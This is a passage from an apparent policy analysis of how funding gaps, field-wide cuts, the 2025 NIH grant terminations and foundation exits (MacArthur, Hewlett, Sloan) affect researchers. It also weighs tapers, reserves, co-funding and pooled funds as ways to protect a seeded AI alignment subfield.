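Tham considered the publication estimates too imprecise to settle whether interruptions reduce research output. But the estimates are close to zero, with margins of roughly a few percent, so a large and lasting fall in a lab head's papers seems unlikely. A lab head could spend the gap writing up old results, in which case publication counts would not show the loss of a postdoc who had been about to start something new.

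The number of labs that face a gap depends partly on how the funder handles uncertainty. During the government shutdowns of fiscal year 1996, the National Cancer Institute interrupted funding for more than 40% of its renewed R01 grants, while the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, another NIH institute, did so for just over 10%.

### Where the staff went

People who leave a grant's payroll may still work in science, so Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, linked the university payment records to American tax and earnings records, which cover people's later jobs. They again compared staff on interrupted and uninterrupted grants.

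In labs with one R01 grant, a funding interruption raised the probability that someone was not working in the US by 3 percentage points from about 7.5%, a 40% increase. In 2020 census and publication data, about half of those pushed out of US employment appeared to have left the country permanently, and they were 90% less likely to publish in a given year. The effects were larger for graduate students and postdocs.

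People who continued to work in the US earned 20% less than their continuously funded peers. Pay fell most among trainees and other non-faculty staff. A funding gap can therefore do lasting damage to the careers of people in a lab, even if it doesn't affect the lab head's publication record.

These results give a rough check on the earlier models, which assumed that 10% of unfunded researchers leave each month. If a typical interruption lasted three months, 27% of the staff would leave at that rate, whereas a rise of 3 points over the same period is only about 1% a month. However, the NIH figure doesn't count people who left their research topic but kept working in the US, such as those who took a software job or moved to a lab with a different research question. The true rate of leaving a research topic was therefore probably higher than 1% a month, though these data don't suggest it was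 as high as 10%.

These estimates also give a rough cost for preventing a departure. Three months of spending at the median lab with one R01 is about $51,000. If four people work there and the gap makes each 3 percentage points more likely to stop working in the US, a funder would have to bridge about eight such labs, at a cost of over $400,000, to prevent one such departure. That is expensive if retention is the only aim, but the same money would also pay for three months of research in every lab and prevent other losses, such as the fall in pay.

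### When a whole field loses money

A late renewal affects one lab at a time, and neighbouring labs can often take on some of its staff. Babina, He and colleagues studied something closer to a funding cliff in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*. They found 61 narrow federal research programmes whose funding fell by at least 40% in one year, after two years without a large change, and later recovered. They compared researchers who depended on these programmes with researchers in 210 programmes that never had such a cut. The sample covers 22 universities from 2001 to 2017 and about 18,000 people, of whom 1,300 experienced a cut.

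These cuts came from budget decisions and affected everyone in a field, so the quality of individual researchers is unlikely to explain them. Before the cuts, the researchers' funding and output were also similar to the comparison group's. A funder might still cut a field because its ideas were running out, but a cut reversed within a few years suggests a political cause more than a scientific one.

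Funding for the affected programmes fell by about half on average and returned to its old level in less than three years. But individual researchers' federal funding was about 28% lower after the cut, and the effect persisted through the five years that the study followed them. This is some of the best evidence that a temporary gap can have permanent effects, as the model of irreversible exit predicts.

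The probability of working at a university fell by roughly 15 percentage points from an average of 50%, a relative drop of about 30%. This drop is much larger than the 3 points in the study of late renewals, partly because it includes people who moved to companies. The effect on pay was not significant, possibly because some of the people who left universities found jobs that paid at least as well.

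The researchers also published about 15% less. Faculty accounted for all of the decline, publishing roughly 18% fewer papers each, and the drop was concentrated in basic research and prestigious journals. Its exact size is uncertain because the year-by-year estimates for total publications are noisy. The decline is consistent with the near-zero effect of late renewals, because these faculty lost funding for years rather than months.

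All these effects came from people who had not recently won a grant when the cut arrived. This fits the earlier timing model, in which researchers are safe if their grants outlast the gap. It also means the averages understate the harm to people whose money was about to run out.

Other funders replaced part of the loss. In fields that received any private money, researchers' private funding rose by 29%, and their total funding fell by only 14%. The work also changed as the funding shifted. Researchers became about twice as likely to be named on a patent in a given year, though from a base of only 0.23%, and the extra patents were mostly less influential. More than 40% of patents owned by private firms belonged to a company that had funded the research. Researchers also founded far fewer high-tech start-ups, although that estimate has a very wide margin of error.

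### The NIH boom and the squeeze

Rapid growth can create a funding cliff even if the budget never falls. Congress roughly doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, from just under $14 billion to about $27 billion. The budget then grew more slowly than research costs, and the success rate for research project grant applications fell from about 30% in 2003 to 20% in 2006.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose an agency has 100 active grants, each lasting four years at the same yearly cost, and 25 of them end each year. Its budget then grows by 15% a year for five years, which doubles it. In the fifth year it can make 66 new grants. If the budget then stops growing, it can make only 42 in the sixth year, because the only money available for new grants comes from those that are ending. The number of new grants falls by 36% even though the agency's total spending has not fallen.

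Universities had expanded during the boom and trained more scientists who needed grants of their own, so applicants kept arriving after the new money stopped. This episode is weaker causal evidence than the studies of interruptions and cuts because the squeeze affected all of biomedicine at once, leaving no comparison group. It is better evidence of how the squeeze arose than of how many people left.

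Coefficient Giving expects its AI spending to almost triple in 2026. Whether a pause in that growth would cause an NIH-style squeeze depends on how it budgets. An agency that pays each year's grant instalments from that year's budget is vulnerable to such a squeeze. A foundation that sets aside the full cost of each grant when it makes it can make as many new grants the following year on a flat budget. It could still have trouble later, when everyone it funded in the boom applies for renewal at about the same time. Fellowships that expand to match the boom would add more applicants, as the universities did in the NIH's case.

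### Longer funding for individual scientists

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research foundation, funds selected scientists for long periods, tolerates early failure, and leaves them free to change direction. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) have shorter review cycles and defined deliverables, and they are hard to renew if the project fails. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) compared scientists funded under the two systems.

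According to Slate, the study compared investigators whom HHMI appointed in 1993–95 with winners of other prestigious early-career awards, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships. HHMI picks outstanding people, so a comparison with the average NIH scientist would mean little. The economists gave more weight to the comparison scientists who most resembled the HHMI group, then looked at how each group's work changed. The HHMI investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and were more likely to move into new lines of research.

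This is a reason not to review grants very often, at least for exploratory work. The earlier case for staged funding depended on a project's first-year results showing whether it was sound. Scientists who know they will lose their grant if the first year fails have a reason to choose safer projects, and the funder never learns what the riskier ones would have produced.

The result doesn't isolate the effect of grant length. HHMI also offers freedom, prestige and generous support, any of which could have helped, and its investigators had already shown exceptional ability. Five years of money might work the same way for an established theorist, but the study gives little reason to expect that it would for someone just out of a training programme. The study also measures research output, not whether people stayed in their field.

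### The grant terminations of 2025

*How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers’ demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the NIH unexpectedly ended 2,291 active grants in early 2025, withdrawing $2.45 billion. The team also found that another 1,534 grants were frozen partway through, between February and August, according to *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts* (2026), an article by CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota news service. Many terminations targeted subjects that the new administration opposed, and in that respect they resemble Good Ventures' 2024 withdrawal more than a late renewal.

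The 2025 NIH grant cuts fell disproportionately on early-career researchers, from graduate students to assistant professors. R&D World's *Women, early-career scientists bore the brunt of 2025 NIH grant cuts* reports the researchers' view that this group is so vulnerable because they typically concentrate on a single grant. This agrees with Tham's results for labs with one R01, but Oliveira and colleagues describe who lost money and do not estimate the effects of the loss.

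Researchers whose grants ended in 2025 were also applying for new money in an unusually bad year, much like FTX grantees in 2023. The NIH issued 12,588 grants in 2025, 22% fewer than its average of 16,099 a year from 2015 to 2024, according to ITIF's *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025), a brief from a think tank that campaigns for more support for science and technology. R01 awards fell by 24%.

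It is too early to know how many of these people will leave research. Tax records, which Tham and colleagues used, could best answer this, but they take years to become available. Surveys are faster but less reliable. A team at the University of California, San Diego wrote to 1,918 investigators with terminated grants and received 941 replies, according to CIDRAP's *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest*. Because about half did not reply, a later count of who stayed in science could have the same bias as the MATS alumni surveys.

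Even with good records, comparing the careers of scientists who lost grants with those of scientists who kept them would need care, because the terminated grants differed in subject from those that survived and the NIH later restored some of them. *Effect of the 2025 National Institutes of Health grants disruption*, a study of 80,976 active awards, adjusts for differences between grants when it estimates the risk to first-time grant holders. A follow-up of careers would need similar adjustments. It would also have to separate the effect of losing a grant from the effect of fearing cuts, since scientists whose grants continued feared them too.

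### How far the results apply to alignment

The people in the NIH studies all worked in university labs, and their universities could move some of them to another grant or give them teaching. Independent alignment researchers have no such employer, so a funding gap should cause more of them to leave. Alignment PhD students are in much the same position as biomedical ones, so the trainee results probably apply to them fairly well.

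Short grants also make alignment researchers more vulnerable to funding gaps. In any six-month period, 10–13% of evenly spaced four- or five-year grants expire, compared with all six-month grants. A pause in grantmaking that affects one in eight biomedical labs could therefore affect every member of a group of independent alignment researchers on six-month grants. These researchers also can't apply for renewal one or two years before their funding ends.

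The late-renewal studies probably understate the effect of a true funding cliff, because all those labs eventually got their money. Researchers who expect a renewal have much more reason to wait than those whose programme has closed for good. The field-wide cuts are a better guide to what happens after a permanent closure, though an imperfect one, because even those cuts were reversed within three years.

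Outside offers should also increase departures from a seeded subfield. NIH staff who stayed in American jobs after a funding interruption earned 20% less, but many alignment researchers could earn several times more at an AI company, so higher pay after a gap would not show that the gap was harmless. Some of those company jobs are in alignment, so good offers may increase the number of researchers who leave the subfield while reducing the number who leave alignment altogether, whereas a postdoc who can find no other research post has to leave research.

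Being able to work without a laboratory should soften a funding gap, but only partly. A theorist with six months of savings can continue almost as before, whereas a biologist needs money to keep a mouse colony alive. But even in biomedicine, most of the money goes on people. The median NIH lab with one R01 spent $13,900 of its $17,100 a month on staff. Theorists also have rent to pay, and researchers who train or test large models may lose access to the computing power they need.

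A funding gap should drive more people out of alignment when money is scarce across the field, as in 2023, than in 2026, when funding is growing quickly.

For an independent researcher on a short grant from a sole funder, nearly all of these differences point towards a larger effect than the one measured at the NIH, so 3 percentage points is best read as a minimum. In a subfield of 40 people, that minimum is about one extra departure. An effect as large as the 15-point fall in university employment would mean six, although that fall measures departures from universities, not from a research topic. By contrast, a professor with a secure salary will probably keep the job but may drop the research question, as faculty affected by the field-wide cuts partly did when private money replaced federal grants.

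## Programme designs that plan for handover

Foundations sometimes deliberately stop funding a whole field, and these exits are closer to what a seeded subfield faces than the NIH's late renewals are. Three exits by American foundations are documented well enough to compare: MacArthur's from nuclear security, Hewlett's from cyber policy, and Sloan's from the study of indoor microbes.

### Three foundations that left

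The MacArthur Foundation had funded work on nuclear weapons policy since the 1980s. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) put its giving at about $15 million of the $47 million a year that private donors spent on nuclear issues, or 32%. One grantee recalled that MacArthur's own estimate was around 45%. Some groups depended on the foundation far more than either figure suggests, because they had few other major funders.

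MacArthur had always meant the latest phase of this work to be temporary, but it ended the programme early after a 2020 review found no clear path to its goals in the time left. Grantees learned of the decision by email in February 2021, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding*. John Tierney, who ran an arms control group, doubted that anyone he knew in the field had expected it.

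The foundation then spent about $30 million over three years on a final set of grants, or roughly $10 million a year, so its funding fell by about a third and then stopped. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) reports that $12.8 million of this went to ten established organisations as flexible support while they looked for other donors. Nearly half found some replacement money before the programme closed. Most grantees were anxious but hopeful, though a couple felt confident about the future and a couple thought their organisation or the whole field was in crisis.

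The funder spent another $5.5 million on bringing new people and organisations into the field, an odd choice given that it was leaving. A few grantees observed that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. These accounts are anecdotal, but they fit the NIH evidence that junior people suffer most from a funding gap.

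Some new money arrived. Longview expected to give about $10 million a year, so Toma forecast a gap of only about $5 million a year after 2023. But that forecast is for the field as a whole, and a group that MacArthur had funded gains nothing if Longview funds a different one. In January 2026, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) announced 20 grants. Eight of them, worth about $3 million, came through a new consortium with Longview, Founders Pledge and others. Carnegie had been one of the two largest funders before MacArthur left, and is now the largest.

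Toma also predicted, with very high confidence, a massive and possibly irreversible loss of experts. Nobody appears to have counted how many experts left. MacArthur's evaluators held their last interviews in July 2024, and the final projects were due to finish that year, so the evaluators could not have seen most of the effect.

The Hewlett Foundation gave grantees much more warning that its funding would end. In 2014 it made a five-year commitment to fund cyber policy, which includes hacking, encryption and surveillance. In November 2017 its board renewed the programme through 2023, which gave grantees six years to prepare. The programme's funding totalled $163.6 million. Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023), which Hewlett commissioned, calls the foundation a near-sole funder when it entered the field but gives no percentage for its share of funding.

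Hewlett started with one-time grants of $15 million each to MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and later concentrated its think tank money on fewer, larger and longer grants. In an evaluation published in October 2023, before the programme had ended, many interviewees were confident that the university centres and degree programmes would last. It was unclear whether the think tanks and other nonprofits had the money to continue. Universities have tuition income and permanent staff, which probably explains much of the difference.

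Other donors were hard to recruit. Programme head Kelly Born said funders either saw no clear way into cybersecurity or thought it was not philanthropy's job, according to Inside Philanthropy's *A Tech Industry Pioneer Targets Cybersecurity*. Hewlett and two smaller donors, Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the Gula Tech Foundation, signed a public letter asking wealthy people to give more. Hewlett was also still making large first-time grants near the end. In 2022 and 2023 it gave $5–6 million each to four colleges and universities that mainly serve minority students. Some interviewees wished these grants had come early enough for the recipients to benefit from the meetings and support that older grantees had received.

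Of the three, the Sloan Foundation is the closest to a funder that seeds a scientific subfield. From 2004 it spent about $51 million over 15 years on the microbes that live in buildings, a topic that fell between microbiology and engineering. Its *Microbiology of the Built Environment* lists among the programme's aims dedicated federal funding and a research community that would outlast the programme. There is no published figure for Sloan's share of the field's funding, but *Building science to advance research in the microbiology of the built environment*, a workshop report, credits about $35 million of Sloan grants with starting much of the recent work. The public record doesn't show how much notice grantees had or what they received when the programme ended.

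Hicks, Coil and colleagues (2019), in *Network analysis to evaluate the impact of research funding on research community*, tested whether a community had formed by mapping which researchers had published together. They compared researchers in Sloan's programme with prolific authors in the same journals. About 10% of all possible pairs in the Sloan group had written a paper together, against less than 2.5% in the comparison group. The Sloan group's smaller size explains only part of this difference. But the team had selected its members because they had written Sloan-funded papers, which makes links between them more likely. Two members of the team had also worked on microBEnet, a Sloan-funded network for the field.

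The data end in 2018, so they describe the community while it still had Sloan's money. *Viruses in the Built Environment (VIBE) meeting report* (2020) credited Sloan with laying the foundation for contact between disciplines and warned that the field needed to attract more funding to keep it going. The research was still active in 2026, when Dannemiller, Nastasi and three colleagues, all at universities, argued in *Microbiology of the Built Environment* that it should move from cataloguing microbes to practical uses such as detecting mould and disease. But Covid gave people a new reason to care about indoor air, so the field's survival may owe as much to the pandemic as to Sloan's planning.

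| | MacArthur | Hewlett | Sloan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the field's private money | 32–45% | Near-sole funder at entry | No figure |
| Notice | About three years | Six years | Not on record |
| Final grants | $30 million over three years | Included $5–6 million each to four colleges | Not on record |
| Replacement money | Some, for nearly half of ten core groups | Unclear for think tanks | Amount unknown |
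| What survived | Core groups, most of them worried | University programmes expected to last | Research still active in 2026 |

### Notice and staggered end dates

Giving grantees early notice that funding will end requires almost nothing of the funder. A student can finish a degree before the money ends, and a nonprofit can approach other donors before it is desperate. The main weakness is that grantees may not believe the notice. Hewlett's five-year cyber programme ran for ten years, and people who have seen one extension may well wait for another.

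Giving grantees vague notice of an exit is worse. Hewlett also funded nuclear security, and ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) records that the foundation intended the programme to be temporary from its start in 2008 but set no end date. It extended the programme in 2011 and made its last grants in 2014. MacArthur's staff concluded from their own exit that a funder should have a concrete plan for the end from the start and explain it clearly to grantees.

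Staggered end dates prevent a short funding gap from affecting everyone at once, as the earlier models showed. They require some extra administration because the funder has to run several small rounds instead of one. In a fixed-term programme, they don't help when the programme itself ends unless the last grants also finish at different times, which amounts to a taper.

### What a two-year taper costs

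Suppose a five-year, $10 million programme pays 20 researchers $100,000 a year each. Without a taper, it pays for 100 researcher-years and then stops. There are two obvious ways to add a two-year taper without raising the budget. The programme can keep the full team for four years and shrink it over years five and six, or it can start with a smaller team, keep it at full size for five years, and shrink it over years six and seven.

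| Researchers paid for | No taper | Full team, earlier taper | Smaller team, later taper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of years 1–4 | 20 | 20 | 16.7 |
| Year 5 | 20 | 12 | 16.7 |
| Year 6 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Year 7 | 0 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Total researcher-years | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The earlier taper takes eight researcher-years ($800,000) out of year five, while the later one takes almost 17 ($1.67 million) out of the first five years. If research loses 10% of its value with each year of delay, the earlier taper loses the equivalent of about half a researcher-year at the start of the programme, and the later one loses about four. Keeping the full team and starting the taper sooner therefore loses much less value, unless the research needs five years at full strength.

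The benefit of a taper depends on the other donors. Suppose they can take on eight of these researchers a year and won't pay for anyone the programme still supports. Without a taper, all 20 need new money when year five ends. Eight get it and the other 12 wait a year. At the 10% monthly exit rate used earlier, only three or four of those 12 would remain by then, so the subfield would keep about 11 people. With the taper described earlier, eight researchers need new money after year four, four after year five and eight after year six, so the donors could fund all 20.

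The taper is most useful when other funders are interested in the topic but need time to assess people and find the money. That is probably the position of a subfield that has produced some good papers but whose work few grantmakers know. The taper doesn't help if no other donor wants to fund the topic, and it is unnecessary if other donors could take on all 20 at once.

A programme also has to choose whose money to cut. The example ends some grants early, which lets the funder keep its best people longest but gives the others less time. A programme could instead reduce every grant by 40% in year five and 60% in year six. Researchers with a university post or a working partner might manage on that. Many others would leave, and those who stayed would each need a donor to pay part of their salary.

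### Money set aside for afterwards

An exit grant serves a similar purpose to a taper, but the recipient decides how to use it. With $1 million, a group of 20 could keep everyone for six months or ten people for a year. MacArthur gave its ten core organisations an average of $1.28 million each in flexible support, which they could use for fundraising. The drawback is that the funder can't spend the same money on anything else.

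Recipients can also use an exit grant to carry on as before. Tierney's group was still "keeping our channels open" with MacArthur in the hope that it might reconsider. Toma warns of the related problem of "philanthropic life-support", where a sole funder gives an organisation enough to survive for years but not enough to do its work properly. Exit grants also require a solvent funder, so FTX could not have given them to its grantees when it collapsed.

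Reserves protect a group against a funder's sudden exit because the group already holds the money. In the example, the programme could spend $9.9 million to pay 18 researchers for five years and leave them all with six months' funding, but it would support two fewer researchers than it could without reserves. The usual difficulty is that a donor comparing two equally good groups has a reason to help the one with less in the bank, so a group that builds reserves may raise less. Reserves can also be clawed back if the donor goes bankrupt. A funder can reduce the first problem by agreeing in writing not to count a reserve of, say, six months against the next grant.

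An endowment is a reserve large enough to fund a programme indefinitely. At a spending rate of 4% a year, each $1 of annual income needs $25 of capital. Keeping all 20 researchers would take $50 million, five times the programme's budget. The original $10 million would support four people indefinitely, but they would need 25 years to do as much work as the full team could do in five.

An endowment is a poor choice for research that has to be finished before AI becomes much more capable. It makes more sense for something like a shared archive or a small prize, where continuity matters more than speed. An endowment also needs trustees who care about the subject, and it can lose value in the same market crash that ruins other donors.

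### Making other donors pay a share

A co-funding condition makes part of a grant depend on money from elsewhere. A programme might pay a group's full budget for two years, then at most 80%, then at most 60%. The group has to find other supporters while it still has a secure income, and the funder learns early whether anyone else values the work. Open Philanthropy's match for the Long-Term Future Fund was milder because it rewarded outside donations without making the fund's existing grants depend on them.

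Hewlett's experience gives some support for bringing in other funders early. Some interviewees told Informing Change that more funders would have taken part if Hewlett had approached them as partners at the start. They thought its large early grants had made other donors feel unnecessary, as the earlier model of waiting donors predicts. But Informing Change thought it made sense for Hewlett to go first, since few foundations will risk money on work whose effects are uncertain and hard to measure. The evaluators could not observe what would have happened if Hewlett had waited for partners, and it might just have started later.

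A co-funding condition in the first year also burdens researchers directly, because they have to raise money when they have nothing to show a second donor. One Hewlett grantee valued being able to hire people and let them learn the field without immediately having to raise money for their own work, and an early condition takes that freedom away. It seems better to delay the condition until year three but start talking to possible partners in year one.

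The main objection to co-funding is that it favours popular topics. Suppose two equally good groups each need $1 million, and a funder offers to match whatever they raise elsewhere. One group works on a topic well known to donors and raises $400,000. The other works on an obscure mathematical problem and raises $50,000. Matching brings their incomes to $800,000 and $100,000, which doubles the gap between them. If the funder entered the second field because nobody else would pay for it, matching means the funder gives that field little money for the same reason.

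A lower required share for obscure work would help, and so would counting a host university's contribution of salaries or office space, but neither removes the problem. If a subfield still has no second donor after several years, its first funder has to decide for itself whether other donors are wrong not to fund it, as they sometimes will be.

### University posts and independent organisations

A university post can outlast any programme because the university eventually pays the salary. Endowing a post that costs $200,000 a year in total would take about $5 million. Paying for the first five years, in return for the university's promise to continue, would take about $1 million. Even at that price, ten posts would use up the whole $10 million, leaving nothing for students or for anyone who doesn't want an academic career.

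Hewlett's university programmes and the continuing work on indoor microbes are encouraging, but a professor can stay at a university and stop working on the funded topic, as happened with some of the 2015 grantees. Naming a post for a narrow topic makes this less likely, but it also makes it harder to drop a topic that turns out to be mistaken.

Permanent posts can preserve weak agendas in this way. A professor appointed to study one approach to corrigibility has an incentive to keep finding it promising, train students in it and review papers that support it. The end of a three-year grant would be a chance to stop. The argument is weaker for a post in alignment generally, whose holder can abandon a failed idea without resigning. Permanent posts in every other subject carry the same risk, and universities accept it because some good questions take more than three years to answer. For a subfield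 whose central idea nobody has properly tested, broad posts for good researchers seem safer than narrow ones.

Independent organisations are quicker to set up. A nonprofit such as MATS can employ a team, hold reserves and accept money from donors who would not give to another foundation's programme. If running one takes two full-time people, paying them from the example budget would leave money for 18 researchers instead of 20, though a fiscal sponsor would cost less.

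Independence doesn't bring in money by itself, as MIRI's former agent foundations team found. Even Hewlett's well-connected think tanks faced an uncertain future. An organisation can also outlive its purpose. Because its staff need jobs and its director has to raise their salaries, it may drift towards whatever work donors currently favour. Toma, who once closed a nonprofit herself, argued that some nuclear groups should treat MacArthur's exit as a time to merge or shut down. A founding grant could require the board to consider both options after five years.

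### New money or only new channels

Several recent arrangements let more than one donor fund alignment research. Whether they protect a subfield depends on who provides the money and who decides where it goes.

In November 2025 Coefficient Giving organised its programmes into funds that other donors can join. Because these donors' money is separate from Good Ventures', some of it would probably remain if Good Ventures withdrew funding again, as it did in 2024. Coefficient still mostly decides which grants to make.

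The Survival and Flourishing Fund does more to separate assessing applicants from providing the money. Each evaluator estimates how valuable each further dollar would be to each applicant. The donor decides how much weight each evaluator gets, and software then lets the evaluators take turns directing small sums to whichever applicant they value most at that point. Applicants don't need a majority, so one enthusiastic evaluator can fund an obscure agenda that a committee would turn down. But an agenda that only one evaluator supports can lose its funding when the fund picks different evaluators for the next round.

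Moskovitz's share of the 2026 main round makes the round larger and gives other people a say in how to spend money that might otherwise have gone through Coefficient. This adds independent judgement but little protection against a fall in his fortune.

Lightcone Commons looks stronger on money. Unless Moskovitz has increased his contribution since the launch, about $40 million of its expected 2026 money will come from other donors. Some of them may be moving donations they would have made elsewhere in AI safety, in which case the field gains a channel and a new set of opinions but not much new money. Lightcone Commons had existed for less than a year in 2026, and donors who join one round can skip the next. Until several donors have given for two or three years, a group would be unwise to treat it as a second permanent funder.

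The UK AI Security Institute's pooled fund, the Alignment Project, probably adds the most independence. Taxpayers supply part of the money, and the institute's own researchers know the subject well enough to judge proposals without following a foundation's lead. When the project launched in 2025, its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

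Those partners bring both benefits and drawbacks. Schmidt Sciences already funded AI safety, and companies may offer computing time, which can't cover salaries. Companies also have some interest in which safety problems look important, though a pooled fund run by public officials limits their influence over any one grant. The larger risk is political, because a new minister can change the institute's priorities as abruptly as ARIA changed its own. But a government's decision to withdraw would have little to do with the price of technology shares.

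A subfield funded by both the Alignment Project and Coefficient would be considerably safer than one funded by Coefficient and an intermediary that relies on Coefficient's money. However, few groups can choose their funders. The Alignment Project pays for research proposals, so it is of little use to a team that needs general support, a reserve or a director's salary.

### Whether a planned exit keeps people out

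A funder that announces its own departure may find it harder to recruit researchers. The best candidates usually have other good options, and a senior researcher with a family may not move for a job that ends in five years. Universities might also hesitate to create posts in a subject whose main funder plans to leave. If enough good people stay away, the programme will not be worth taking over.

A post's stated end date is a disadvantage only compared with a job that is likely to last longer, such as a tenure-track post or a place on a company safety team. Many people would prefer a guaranteed five-year post to a one-year grant with an 80% chance of renewal each year. Both last five years on average, but the grant has a 20% chance of ending after the first year, and its holder spends part of every year applying for the next one.

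The three foundations' experience offers little evidence that stated time limits deter organisations. One grantee said their group would never have started work on cyber policy without Hewlett, even though Hewlett had described the programme as temporary. But an individual who gives up a doctorate or a secure job takes a much bigger risk than an established institution that takes on a five-year project, and nobody seems to have measured how end dates affect the individual's choice.

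A funder could ask everyone who turns down an offer whether a longer term would have changed their mind. It could also randomly offer some successful applicants three years and others five, then compare acceptance rates. If the longer offer attracted much better researchers, the programme could pay for the extra years by hiring fewer people.
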